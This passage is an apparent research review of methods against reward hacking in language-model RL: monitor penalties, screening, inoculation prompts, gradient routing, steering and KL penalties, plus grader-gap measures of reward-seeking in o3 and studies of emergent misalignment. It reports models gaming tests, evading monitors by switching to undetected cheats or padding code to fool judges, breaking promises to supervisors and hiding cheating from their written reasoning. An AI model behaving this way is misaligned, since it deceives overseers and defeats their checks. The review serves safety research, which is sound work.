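Like Goodfire's penalty, most of the alternatives depend on a signal that separates cheating from honest work. They differ in what the developer does with a rollout that a monitor has flagged. The developer can penalise it, discard it (screening), or let the model learn from it in a part of the network that the developer later removes. Other methods change the prompt or constrain the model's representations, so they need no monitor during training.

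### Penalties and screening

Whether a penalty deters cheating depends on how often the monitor catches a cheat and on how much honest work earns. Suppose honest work earns 0.3 on average, while a cheat earns 1 if the monitor misses it and −1 if the monitor flags it. If the monitor flags a share d of all cheats, the average cheat earns

(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−1) = 1 − 2d

This is more than 0.3 whenever d is below 0.35, so cheating is still slightly better than honest work under a monitor that catches a third of cheats. On an easier task where honest work earns 0.9, the monitor only needs to catch more than 5% of cheats to deter cheating. On an impossible task, it has to catch more than half.

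A harsher penalty reduces the share of cheats the monitor has to catch. If a flagged cheat earns −3 and honest work earns 0.3, that share is only 17.5%. But a harsher penalty also makes false alarms more harmful. If the monitor also flags one honest attempt in ten and that attempt earns −3, honest work earns 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 3 = −0.03 on average, so false alarms cancel the whole reward for honest work.

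Wong and colleagues made a similar calculation for their coding task, where the model earned 3 points for passing and 0.5 for code that compiled. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, cheating was worth 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. The honest figure reflects a solve rate of roughly 35%, the model's level when cheating usually took hold. Both figures are consistent with a penalty of 3 points. With that penalty, an honest attempt would also have been worth 0.8 at the model's starting solve rate of 20%, so the same monitor would have given the model no reason to prefer honesty. This helps explain why adding easier problems reduced cheating.

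A run that has started to become dishonest can also recover if the model's solve rate rises during training. *Honesty Is a Race* predicts that honesty breaks down at a payoff ratio of 1/p, where p is the model's success rate before RL. Some runs just past that threshold became dishonest at first, then recovered as the model got better at the task.

#### Why the detection rate falls

The simple calculation treats the detection rate d as fixed, but training can lower it. Suppose a monitor initially catches 60% of cheats because it detects every cheat of one kind and none of another. The average cheat earns 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which is worse than honest work. But the undetected kind still earns 1, so RL reinforces it and the detection rate drops towards zero.

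Baum considers this a basic flaw in training by reward and penalty, because further training can make a model better at evading the monitor and therefore less safe. A better monitor helps, but developers must keep improving it as models learn to evade it, and if the models are capable enough, developers may not be able to risk falling behind even once. Baum's standard for a safe method is that more training should make a model safer.

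Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, produced the effect in an experiment. They used Countdown-Code, a version of Countdown in which the model returns both a solution and the function that tests it. This allows three cheats:

- replacing the test with one that always passes
- removing the rule that each number may appear only once
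- swapping the problem for an easier one.

The model could cheat by replacing the test or by removing the rule, and the monitor detected only the first. The researchers started from a version of Qwen3-8B that they had already trained on examples. It cheated in 4.7% of rollouts, and the monitor could detect the cheating in 2.0% of rollouts, or about 43% of the cases. When the researchers penalised detected cheating, the model stopped replacing the test but learned to remove the rule in about 26% of rollouts, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no cheating. The result was similar whatever the size of the penalty.

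The experiment shows how misleading a monitor's clean record can be after a model has been trained against that monitor. It does not show how often penalties fail in this way in practice, because the researchers chose monitors and tasks for which they do.

Wong and colleagues' model also found ways around a language-model judge. The share of cheats with a block of explanation after the code was 5% in unmonitored runs and 29% in runs with the judge. The share that printed test cases with labels rose from 5% to 21%. Cheats with these additions were slightly more likely to get past the judge, even though their code still replaced the tests.

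#### How hard to push

A stronger penalty suppresses more cheating, but it also gives the model more incentive to evade detection. Wong and colleagues measured a penalty's strength by comparing its average size with the rest of the reward in the first 20 steps. Light or infrequent penalties did nothing to stop the cheating. At the other extreme, the researchers made the penalty proportional to a probe's score and gave it twice the weight of the reward for a correct solution. In 40% of those runs, the model returned only incorrect answers by the end, because shifting its activations to lower the probe's score had come to affect its reward more than solving the problem did.

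Screening puts less pressure on the model than penalties do, since flagged rollouts are removed, not penalized. That is probably why it prevented the shift in activations in the probe runs. With language-model judges, it had no benefit over penalties. The filtering runs in Goodfire's Countdown experiment showed that even perfect labels may not be enough, possibly because screening removes only rollouts that count as cheats. If a model writes its own test function and also solves the problem, the monitor may not flag the rollout, so training continues to reward rewriting tests.

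Monitor quality mattered a great deal. Four monitors did about equally well on a fixed set of examples, but the more capable ones lost less accuracy during training. The model trained against GLM 5.1 later solved 19.4% of problems with the loophole closed, while the one trained against Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. Letting the monitor reason first helped Qwen3 but made GLM worse.

A probe built from cheats in earlier runs of the same task also did well, stopping cheating in every run that repeated the same order of training data. In runs with a new order, it still suppressed cheating, but the model's activations shifted by an average of 0.32 on the probe's 0-to-1 scale. One of Goodfire's Countdown directions likewise came from the model's own Countdown rollouts, which may partly explain why it worked so well.

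Wong and colleagues then combined what they had learned by using a lower threshold for raising an alarm, easier problems, a stronger judge and, for probes, screening instead of penalties. They tested this on a medical task where patients suggested a diagnosis, which was wrong half the time. A correct answer earned 1, but agreeing with a wrong suggestion earned 0.5, and the model learned to agree. A simple probe penalty did not help. The improved probe method cut the cheating rate by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, and lowered performance by only 1.2 points. The improved judge method cut it by 23.2 points without lowering performance. In the biography task, where the probe had worked poorly, a better judge with a lower threshold cut invented facts by 86.2 points.

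Penalties and screening are therefore better than the coding results alone suggest, at least when the developer knows what kind of cheating to look for. But across the three tasks, Wong and colleagues found no method that removed cheating completely without affecting performance, and they don't consider monitors a substitute for carefully built tasks.

#### Removing the temptation

*Maco-RL* gives an example of careful task-building. After finding that models copied existing solutions, the developers removed the project history, build files, installed copies and parallel source folders that contained the answers. They also restored the protected test files before grading, so that a model's changes to the tests could not affect its score. Removing a shortcut prevents the model from learning it without creating pressure to hide cheating, but this works only for shortcuts that someone has found.

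Impossible tasks need a different solution, because honest work on them earns nothing. Hochberg examines two options, used alongside penalties or in place of them, that do not always favour concealment. One is to withdraw the reward for a cheat without adding a penalty. In the earlier example, a flagged cheat would then earn 0 instead of −1, which halves what a model gains by hiding it. But this deters cheating less, because cheating would remain worthwhile until the monitor caught 70% of cheats.

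The other way is to reward a model for honestly reporting that it cannot solve a task. If that report earns a reward of 0.6 on an impossible task, the share of cheats that the monitor has to catch to deter cheating falls from 50% to 20%. But this requires knowing which tasks are impossible. If every report of failure earned 0.6, a model that could earn only 0.3 by trying would earn more by giving up.

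The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a partial answer to this problem. When no attempt at a task succeeded, the developers had other models investigate whether the task was hard, badly specified or broken, or whether the grader was at fault. The developers used the results to diagnose their tasks, but the same judgements could in principle also be used to reward honest reports of failure.

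### Giving permission during training

Inoculation prompting leaves the reward unchanged and lets the model keep cheating during training. The developer permits the shortcut in the training prompt, then removes that permission before release. The developer hopes the model learns to take shortcuts when someone allows them and carries little of this behavior over to ordinary prompts.

The method can also work because permission makes the model more likely to cheat before training starts, so training has less to change. Log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), give a rough measure of this effect, where p is the chance that the model cheats. Suppose a model cheats 5% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 80% of the time with permission, and training continues until it cheats 99% of the time.

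| | Log-odds at the start | Log-odds at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | −2.9 | 4.6 | 7.5 |
| Prompt with permission | 1.4 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

If the entire change of 3.2 carried over to ordinary prompts, the model would cheat 57% of the time, compared with 99% after training without permission. If half carried over, the rate would be 21%. On these assumptions, inoculation limits what the model learns but prevents cheating only if almost none of the change carries over.

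Anthropic's experiments produced the best-known evidence for the method. Failure First, a website that summarises research papers, reports that in these experiments, adding a line to the system prompt that described reward hacking as acceptable or intended for the task reduced misalignment beyond the cheating itself by 75% to 90%. The model still cheated on the training tasks, so a developer who wants to prevent that needs an additional method.

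Ward and colleagues tested whether the cheating persisted without the permission. In Countdown-Code, inoculation reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and the model solved fewer problems honestly than with the researchers' own method. They tried several prompts and reported the strongest, so a developer who picked a prompt without testing it might do worse. Inoculation did better when only half of the prompts allowed cheating, matching the researchers' method.

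These results differ less than they appear to, because Anthropic measured broad misalignment while Ward and colleagues measured cheating. They also suggest that giving a model permission to cheat has a practical limit, because the model may cheat more often in training and gets no practice at the task in rollouts where it takes a shortcut.

Unlike penalties, this method does not use a monitor to compute the reward, so the model gains nothing by disguising a cheat. A monitor that reads the model's rollouts is therefore more likely to stay useful.

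### Confining the cheating to removable parameters

Ward and colleagues' own method is Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning (GRAFT). The model still learns from cheats, but GRAFT is meant to store what the model learns from them in a separate part of the network, which the researchers then delete.

They begin by freezing the original model and adding two sets of new neurons to every layer. One set, the "retain" adapter, is meant to hold what the model learns about doing the task. The other, the "forget" adapter, is meant to hold what it learns about cheating. Training then works as follows:

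1. The model attempts the task with both adapters switched on, and the grader scores each attempt as usual.
2. A monitor flags some of the attempts as cheats, without changing their rewards.
3. A flagged attempt updates only the forget adapter, at twice the usual strength.
4. An unflagged attempt updates both adapters.
5. In parallel, the model practises a related "anchor" task with only the retain adapter switched on, so that this adapter learns to work alone.
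6. After training, the researchers remove the forget adapter.

In the earlier group of eight attempts, GRAFT leaves the flagged cheat out of the group average, and the cheat and the honest solution both get an advantage of +0.86. For the retain adapter, this is the same as screening, because it is never trained on the cheat. But the forget adapter learns the cheat at full reward, so the model keeps using a cheat that the monitor detects, and training doesn't push it toward cheats that the monitor would miss.

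#### What the tests found

The largest RL test used Qwen3-8B on Countdown-Code, with the same monitor, which could recognise only one of the three cheats. With both adapters on, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of rollouts, but removing the forget adapter reduced cheating of all kinds to nearly zero. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before RL, on a par with the best of the other methods. Cheats that the monitor could not recognise never became more common than at the start.

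A control run trained both adapters on every rollout and then removed one. It solved as many problems but still cheated about 22% of the time. The improvement therefore came from separating the updates, not just from removing some neurons.

The researchers also trained SmolLM2-135M, a 135-million-parameter model, on six toy tasks. In one, it answered simple questions, such as the colour of a banana. A correct answer earned 1 point, and on questions about colour the grader wrongly added 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor detected all of these except "indeed". The model learned to say "indeed" every time when trained with a penalty. With GRAFT, it kept using both detectable and undetectable words during training, and removing the forget adapter suppressed both. Across the six tasks, GRAFT left less cheating than any other method the researchers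 tried and still improved on the original model's performance.

In these toy tasks, the anchor was the same task with a penalty for flagged cheats, so the retain adapter had some exposure to the monitor. The results therefore reflect a mixture of GRAFT and a mild penalty.

In the test on the largest model, Ward and colleagues used no RL and instead trained Qwen3-32B to imitate stronger models' work on coding tasks with many steps. Half of the examples contained reward hacking, and the training program had labels for only a fifth of those. These labels resemble those from a monitor that rarely raises a false alarm but misses 80% of the cheating.

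The researchers then gave the model trained with GRAFT 99 new tasks with exploitable graders and a prompt that told it to find a shortcut. It did not cheat on any of them. The untrained model cheated on about 30%, and so did a model trained on examples from which the researchers had removed every cheat. The GRAFT model produced correct solutions at the same rate as the model trained on those filtered examples. A version trained without separate updates cheated on roughly 80%.

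That test shows how strongly the method can suppress a behaviour, though Ward and colleagues point out that ignoring an explicit instruction may be undesirable. Without the instruction to cheat, the difference mostly disappeared. Nearly every method held the cheating rate below about 5%, and the version of GRAFT without separate updates solved more tasks. The researchers trained only one model for each method, so small differences between methods mean little.

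#### Why it might catch unseen cheats

An undetected cheat still gets a high reward and updates both adapters, so it is not obvious why removing only the forget adapter should help. Ward and colleagues suggest three explanations. The old cheat already gets a high reward, so the model may not explore new ones. The forget adapter may make all cheating more likely, which leaves the retain adapter with less to learn, much as an inoculation prompt would. Or the forget adapter may already contain features useful for cheating, so most of what the model learns from each new cheat is stored there.

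The first explanation fits Countdown-Code, where undetectable cheats never took hold. It cannot account for the imitation experiment, where the examples were fixed, or for the toy tasks where the model kept producing undetectable cheats. Evidence for the other two explanations is limited. This matters for new tasks because GRAFT fails if what the forget adapter learns about known cheats does not extend to unknown ones.

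GRAFT can also reduce performance. An honest rollout updates both adapters, so some of what the model learns about the task may end up in the forget adapter and be lost when that adapter is removed. If the model with both adapters cheats every time, it produces no honest solutions to learn from. Ward and colleagues report that GRAFT often does worse on the task itself than penalties do. GRAFT also requires an anchor task. Leaving it out made no significant difference in Countdown-Code, but reduced performance to almost zero in two of the six toy tasks.

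Hu and colleagues say the experiments were limited to small models and simple monitors. None of the RL tests involved a language-model judge, a probe or a multi-step task. A Goodfire-style probe could in principle decide which rollouts go to the forget adapter. This would remove the penalty on internal signals and the direct incentive to hide them, but nobody has yet reported such an experiment.

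### Changing representations

Other groups have also used directions in a model's activations to reduce cheating. Preventative steering works like inoculation, but inside the network. The developer adds a cheating direction during training, so that the model learns less of the tendency itself, and removes the direction afterwards. Ward and colleagues tried this on Countdown-Code, using the difference between average activations as the direction. Steering reduced cheating but did not eliminate it, and the model solved fewer problems than with GRAFT.

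#### Steering the finished model

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* tests a method that intervenes each time the model runs instead of changing its training. The study used Qwen3.5-27B on ImpossibleBench, a set of programming problems with deliberately faulty tests that a model can pass only by cheating. Goodfire's Countdown experiment lacked these conditions. The rollouts used to derive the directions for the intervention took up to 120 turns.

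The researchers built one direction by comparing passages in which the model was cheating with passages in which it declined to. They found another by optimisation, training a single vector to make cheating sentences less likely and honest ones more likely while the model itself stayed fixed. They also tried a gentler way of applying a direction, called capping:

new h = h − max(0, h · v − τ) × v

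Here h is the activations, v is a direction of length 1, and τ is a limit. If the limit is 5, capping reduces activations that extend 8 units along v to 5 units and leaves those that extend 4 units unchanged. Ordinary steering would shift both by the same amount, even in passages that have nothing to do with cheating.

Without intervention, the model cheated on 27% of the impossible problems and solved 75% of the original ones. Adding the best optimised vector reduced cheating to zero, and the solve rate was 82%. Capping reduced cheating to 3% or less with no significant loss. The same directions also worked on questions in ordinary language, after the researchers adjusted the thresholds on 91 examples.

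Putting written principles against reward hacking in the prompt is much simpler and worked almost as well: the model cheated on 2% of the impossible problems. The researchers expect this to be less reliable in long tasks, where the instructions may get lost or other agents may contradict them, and they warn that a hostile prompt may undo most of the benefit. Still, developers should test a clear instruction alongside any internal method before crediting that method with the whole improvement.

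The model never trains against the direction, so it has no opportunity to learn to evade it. But the tendency to cheat remains in the model's parameters and may return when the model runs without steering. The study also covers only one model, and the researchers fitted their vectors to a small number of rollouts labelled by another language model.

#### Following the model as it changes

A direction found before training may stop working as the model changes. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Qu, 2026) tests a monitor designed for this problem. The monitor uses Representational Effective Theory (RET), which *Towards Effective Theory of LLMs* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) proposed in May. In physics, an effective theory describes a system with a few summary quantities, as temperature and pressure describe a gas without tracking every molecule.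 RET learns a small set of summary states from a language model's activations, and how the model moves between them.

Qu built the monitor on an early version of a coding model, without using any model-generated examples of cheating. RL then made a later version cheat more, but the unchanged monitor still detected the cheating and located it in the rollout. The sequence of states showed the model moving from working on the problem to reasoning about an exploit and then carrying it out, a progression that a probe scoring each moment separately would not describe.

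Qu also used RET to steer the model's output and, in a separate experiment, to guide training. Both suppressed cheating. Steering preserved successful honest answers, and guided training produced more of them than unguided training did. The monitoring result is an encouraging sign that the monitor can stay accurate as the model drifts during ordinary training. A harder test is to check its accuracy after long training guided by RET, because only that training rewards evading the monitor.

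#### Keeping the model's reading of the task

*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* describes a method that needs no examples of cheating and no monitor. It adds a term to training that keeps the model's understanding of the prompt close to the original model's. A language model assigns probabilities to the next token at every point in a text, including the prompt. The added term penalises differences between the trained model's probabilities and the original model's for tokens in the prompt, but not for tokens in the response.

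The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability from the model in training, q is the probability from the reference model, and the sum covers all possible next tokens. If the reference model gives two tokens a 50% chance each, and the model in training gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37. The divergence is zero when both models give the same probabilities.

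On three tasks of different sizes, the technique kept cheating below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. This may be because learning to cheat involves reading a task differently, for example as a grader to satisfy instead of a problem to solve, and the added term makes that change harder. If so, the technique should work less well on a model that already reads tasks that way before training, since the reference model would preserve the fault.

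### The methods side by side

The results below come from different models, cheats and measures, so a lower number in one row does not mean that method works better. Only the Countdown-Code rows share a test.

| Method | What it needs | Tested on | Cheating that remained | Cost in honest performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple penalty | A monitor | Wong and colleagues: Qwen3-4B, coding | Most runs ended in cheating | Large; little or no gain from training |
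| Improved penalty or screening | A sensitive monitor and easier problems | Wong and colleagues: Qwen3-4B, medical chat | Same level as training without the loophole | 0 to 1.2 points |
| Penalty with a blind spot | A monitor that sees one cheat in three | Ward and colleagues: Qwen3-8B, Countdown-Code | About 26% of rollouts, all undetected | No better than GRAFT |
| Inoculation prompting | A prompt that permits cheating | Ward and colleagues: Qwen3-8B, Countdown-Code | Reduced but not eliminated | Solved fewer problems than GRAFT |
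| GRAFT | A monitor, extra parameters and usually an anchor task | Ward and colleagues: Qwen3-8B, Countdown-Code | Nearly zero | None visible; about 16 points above the starting model |
| Steering or capping in use | Labelled rollouts and access to activations | Qwen3.5-27B, problems with faulty tests | 0% to 3% in the best versions | No significant loss |
| RET-guided training | A monitor built on an earlier version | Qu: a coding model | Less than with unguided training | None; more honest successes |
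| KL penalty on the prompt | A reference model | Three reward hacking tasks | Under 3% | None; accuracy equal or better |
| Goodfire's internal penalty | A cheating direction and access to activations | Qwen3.5-9B, Countdown with a forbidden file | At most 4% on average | Very small |

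## Does less cheating mean the model no longer cares about the score?

A penalty that stops a model from cheating may have weakened its pursuit of the score, or may only have taught it which cheats reduce its reward. The two are hard to tell apart until the grader changes or nobody is grading.

In *Puria's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Puria (2026) distinguishes a model's actions from its motivations. In Puria's account, a high reward makes a model better at the behaviour that earned it and strengthens the motivation behind it. A penalty for cheating should weaken both, but only while the motivation still leads to cheating. Suppose a model thinks about the grader, decides that cheating is too risky and solves the problem honestly. It earns the full reward, which reinforces both the honest work and the habit of thinking about the grader.

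*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the full paper behind their blog post, explains why reward-seeking is hard to correct. When a model has learned the wrong goal, developers usually add training tasks on which the wrong goal and the right one lead to different behaviour. But a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader wants will behave well on those tasks too, so training has nothing to penalise. The paper cites preliminary support from earlier work by Schoen and colleagues, in which alignment training carried over to new situations significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

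A penalty could also remove a mere habit, such as opening every available file, without affecting how much the model cares about its score.

### The grader gap

One way to investigate a model's motive is to change what it believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match. Stating the new belief in the prompt is unreliable, because capable models recognise the test. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues' paper, a model appeared loyal to users, but it had decided to follow their preference because it expected graders to reward that.

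The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore instil the belief through further training. They use synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and papers that treat a false claim as fact. Their test has five steps:

1. The researchers describe a fictional world in which the grader prefers one coding style and another authority, such as the model's users, prefers the opposite.
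2. A language model turns each authority's preference into about 4,600 documents.
3. One copy of the model under test trains on both sets of documents, about 20 million tokens in total.
4. A second copy trains on documents with the two preferences swapped.
5. Both copies do the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses the style in question.

The documents describe what each authority wants but never show AI models complying. If they did, the model could copy the behaviour it had read about, and the result would not be evidence of its motive.

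In the main example, the choice is between two ways to build a list in the programming language Python. A list comprehension does it in one line, such as `[n * 2 for n in numbers]`. A for-loop starts with an empty list and adds the items one at a time. Both produce the same list, so neither is the right answer. The measure is

grader gap = rate(grader likes comprehensions, users like loops) − rate(grader likes loops, users like comprehensions)

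Here "rate" is the share of valid programs that use comprehensions. If the first copy uses them in 80% of its valid programs and the second in 30%, the gap is +50 percentage points, which means the model follows the grader rather than its users. The gap would be negative if the model followed its users, and near zero if it ignored both.

The test includes a second authority because an earlier version with only one gave misleading results. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership would endorse the law and started writing comprehensions. Similarly, a model taught only the grader's taste might assume that its users shared it. Giving the grader and the users opposing preferences rules out that explanation.

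#### Does the test measure what it should?

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership, so they knew the right answer in advance. On short Python tasks, the gaps for each version favoured the authority it was trained to please.

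They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat. For the gpt-oss-120b version, the average gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a version of Kimi K2.5, which fits Redwood's judgement that this model had absorbed the cheating less deeply. Training a model to cheat can therefore make it more responsive to graders in general, even on a question of style where there is nothing to cheat at. The unmodified model's 33-point gap also shows that a model can favour the grader without being trained to cheat.

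### How the gap grew while OpenAI trained o3

The main results come from intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during an RL run focused on capabilities, with no safety training. The researchers measured three style choices (comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors) across 14 sets of programming tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour tended to rise from early to late versions, although the trend was stronger in some sets than in others.

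The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership. RL had made the model more responsive to the grader specifically, not to authority in general.

A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could not complete its task without it. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise. The last column gives the gap in log-odds, the scale used earlier for inoculation prompting, because percentages have little room to move near 0 or 100.

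| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

A model loyal to its developer would have broken more promises when the grader rewarded honesty, because in that case the leadership wanted the task finished. Both versions instead broke fewer, and the difference was much larger for the late version. The pattern was similar in another test, where the model had to falsify regulatory reports or face negative consequences.

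These figures show why a low rate of misbehaviour is weak evidence about motive. Someone who tested only the late copy with the 9% rate would probably call it fairly honest. But the other copy, which came from the same version of o3 and differed only in the documents it had read, broke its promise in 87% of runs. A developer who trains a model not to cheat might likewise see a low rate of cheating in a model that still cares about the score.

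Reading the models' reasoning would have been a poor substitute for this test, because the two versions wrote about their graders at nearly the same rate on a separate set of evaluations (30% to 32% of transcripts).

The method covers only the kinds of task the researchers tried, mostly programming, and a model may think about graders during those tasks but not in ordinary conversation. It also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or for another reason, such as avoiding further changes to itself. The documents have side effects too. Both copies of the early version broke fewer promises after reading them, probably because so much text about honesty made honesty more prominent.

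The results also don't describe o3 as OpenAI released it, because these versions had no safety training. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had studied o3's reasoning says the biggest open question is whether the model's reasoning about reward is "undone" or "masked". The researcher thinks it is "definitely not completely undone".

Evidence from Anthropic's models suggests the same, though it concerns awareness of graders more than motive. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders became more common during training. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward, so the representation was influencing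 its actions.

### A replication that found no effect

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 4 December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, in which the effect did not appear. RLVR is RL with verifiable rewards, such as passing tests. Ai2 has published versions of Olmo from before and after this stage, so an outsider could compare them. vigji released the code, the synthetic documents, the trained additions to the model and every test output, so others can investigate why the effect was absent.

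The difference may lie in the training. Højmark and colleagues expect RL to favour reward-seeking because working out what the grader wants is useful in many environments, whereas a trick that works in one environment may be useless in the next. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if the untrained AI very rarely reasons about reward, provided the training tasks are diverse enough. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more diverse the tasks must be. OpenAI's run probably covered a wider range of tasks than Olmo's, which would explain the result if the mathematical model is right about real training.

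The models were also trained differently. Olmo was trained on example conversations and preferred replies before its RL stage, while the o3 run had no safety training. That earlier training may have given Olmo habits that RL did not remove.

The test may also not have worked on Olmo. The two copies can differ only if the documents change what the model acts on, and Højmark and colleagues found that even their own models often failed to recall the new facts in some environments. The model must also connect the grader in the documents with whatever scores its own work. A less capable model might learn the facts without making that connection, and the gap between its two copies would then be near zero whatever its motives.

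A positive control would help separate these explanations. Researchers could train an Olmo model to cheat and then measure its gap. If the gap rose, as it did for gpt-oss-120b, the test would work on Olmo, and the absence of an effect after ordinary RL would be good evidence that the RL did not make the model seek reward. If the gap stayed at zero, the absence of an effect after ordinary RL would be only weak evidence of this.

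RL did change how Olmo responded to tests in another way. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* compares two 32-billion-parameter versions whose training differed only in that the later one had about three more weeks of RLVR. The later version mentioned being in an evaluation about twice as often. Noticing a test is different from trying to please whoever grades it, so this is compatible with vigji's result. But it complicates any measurement of cheating, because a model that notices the test may behave better than it otherwise would. The same post cites work by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute showing that such awareness makes open-weight models look safer than they are.

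So far, there is strong evidence that RL increased reward-seeking in one OpenAI training run, but vigji's result is a reason not to assume that it does so in every model.

### Does learning to cheat spread to other misbehaviour?

If cheating leads to worse behaviour elsewhere, a technique that prevents it early could matter much more than its effect on test scores suggests. The claim that it does comes from Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which also produced the inoculation results described earlier. Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with RL on programming tasks where those cheats worked. Models that learned to cheat went on to misbehave in unrelated tests.

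Outsiders couldn't repeat this directly, because they had neither Claude's parameters nor Anthropic's training environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, rebuilt the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. They used two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS, and programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them. Three cheats worked:

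- returning an object that claims to be equal to anything
- ending the program with a success code before the tests run
- adding a file that changes the test report to "passed".

In one version of the experiment, the prompt described the cheats and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway under most settings. In the other version, the models were trained on roughly 70,000 synthetic documents about the cheats before RL, and the prompt did not mention the cheats. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

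The researchers gave the trained models six tests of misalignment, adapted from Anthropic's. The next table shows the Olmo runs that learned to cheat after reading the documents. One test, Frame Colleague, accounted for most of the bad behaviour, so the last column shows the average for the other five.

| Run | Average of all six tests | Frame Colleague | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
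| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 2.4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 4.2% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 3.8% |

A 65% rate of misbehaviour on one test is serious. But if cheating had made the models' character worse in general, the misbehaviour should have been spread more evenly across the tests.

Some of the misalignment had causes other than cheating. The researchers trained comparison models in the same way but with the cheats disabled, and the smaller Olmo still became slightly more misaligned. The documents alone raised the misalignment scores of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120B before any RL, whereas Anthropic had found no such effect. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt that described the cheats, GPT-OSS-120B had a lower misalignment score than its comparison models.

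Golechha and colleagues also added a common penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during RL. Olmo 32B still learned to cheat, but its written reasoning more often described a genuine attempt to solve the problem, so someone judging the model by that reasoning could miss the cheating. Models trained with the penalty also showed less misalignment elsewhere. The researchers suggest that cheating without writing about it may reflect memorisation, which would be less likely to change the model's wider behaviour.

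In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on diverse programming tasks that the models could cheat at. The cheating carried over to new environments with a different structure, and both models sought reward more than before. After training, GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. But as the title indicates, the models did not become egregiously misaligned.

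Across these studies, cheating leads more consistently to further cheating and more interest in reward than to malice, which seems to depend on the model and the training. Golechha and colleagues wonder whether larger models would show a stronger effect, since their largest had about 120 billion parameters. A model can pass every test for malice and still do whatever it thinks the grader wants, so passing those tests would not show that a remedy had removed its interest in the score.

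### Measuring the pressure on a motive

The grader gap measures a motive at one point in training. A developer would also want to know which part of training is strengthening or weakening that motive. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), published on 3 December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for this called Trait Selection Decomposition. A trait is any property of a model's behaviour, such as how often it reasons about its grader. The framework quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL, so researchers can test arguments they have so far mostly made in words. The team verified it on several models and training set-ups.

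A closely related calculation shows how one can measure such pressure. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived it independently of Apollo and found that it matches the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. For one training step,

change in trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

Here s is how strongly a rollout shows the trait, and ω is the rollout's probability after the step divided by its probability before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if training tends to favour rollouts that show the trait. E is an average over the model's rollouts before the step, and Δs is the change in s for the same rollout.

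Suppose 20% of rollouts mention the grader, and one training step makes each of them 1.2 times as likely. Their share rises by 4 percentage points, to 24%. The covariance gives the same increase, 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.04. The second term is zero because a rollout that mentions the grader still mentions it after the step.

Training can change a trait that the reward doesn't measure. Soubki and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic with a hint from the user in each prompt. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When the hints were right at least half the time, the model learned to follow almost every hint, including wrong ones in a separate test. Following hints had often produced correct answers, so rewarding those answers also reinforced the habit of following hints. The calculation closely tracked the habit's growth.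 Score-seeking could grow in the same way if it often leads to high-scoring work.

#### What a penalty does to score-seeking

The equation also shows when a penalty on cheating would weaken the motive. As a simplification, assume that each step changes a rollout's probability in proportion to its advantage. If p is the share of rollouts in which the model is thinking about its score, and η is the size of the step, then

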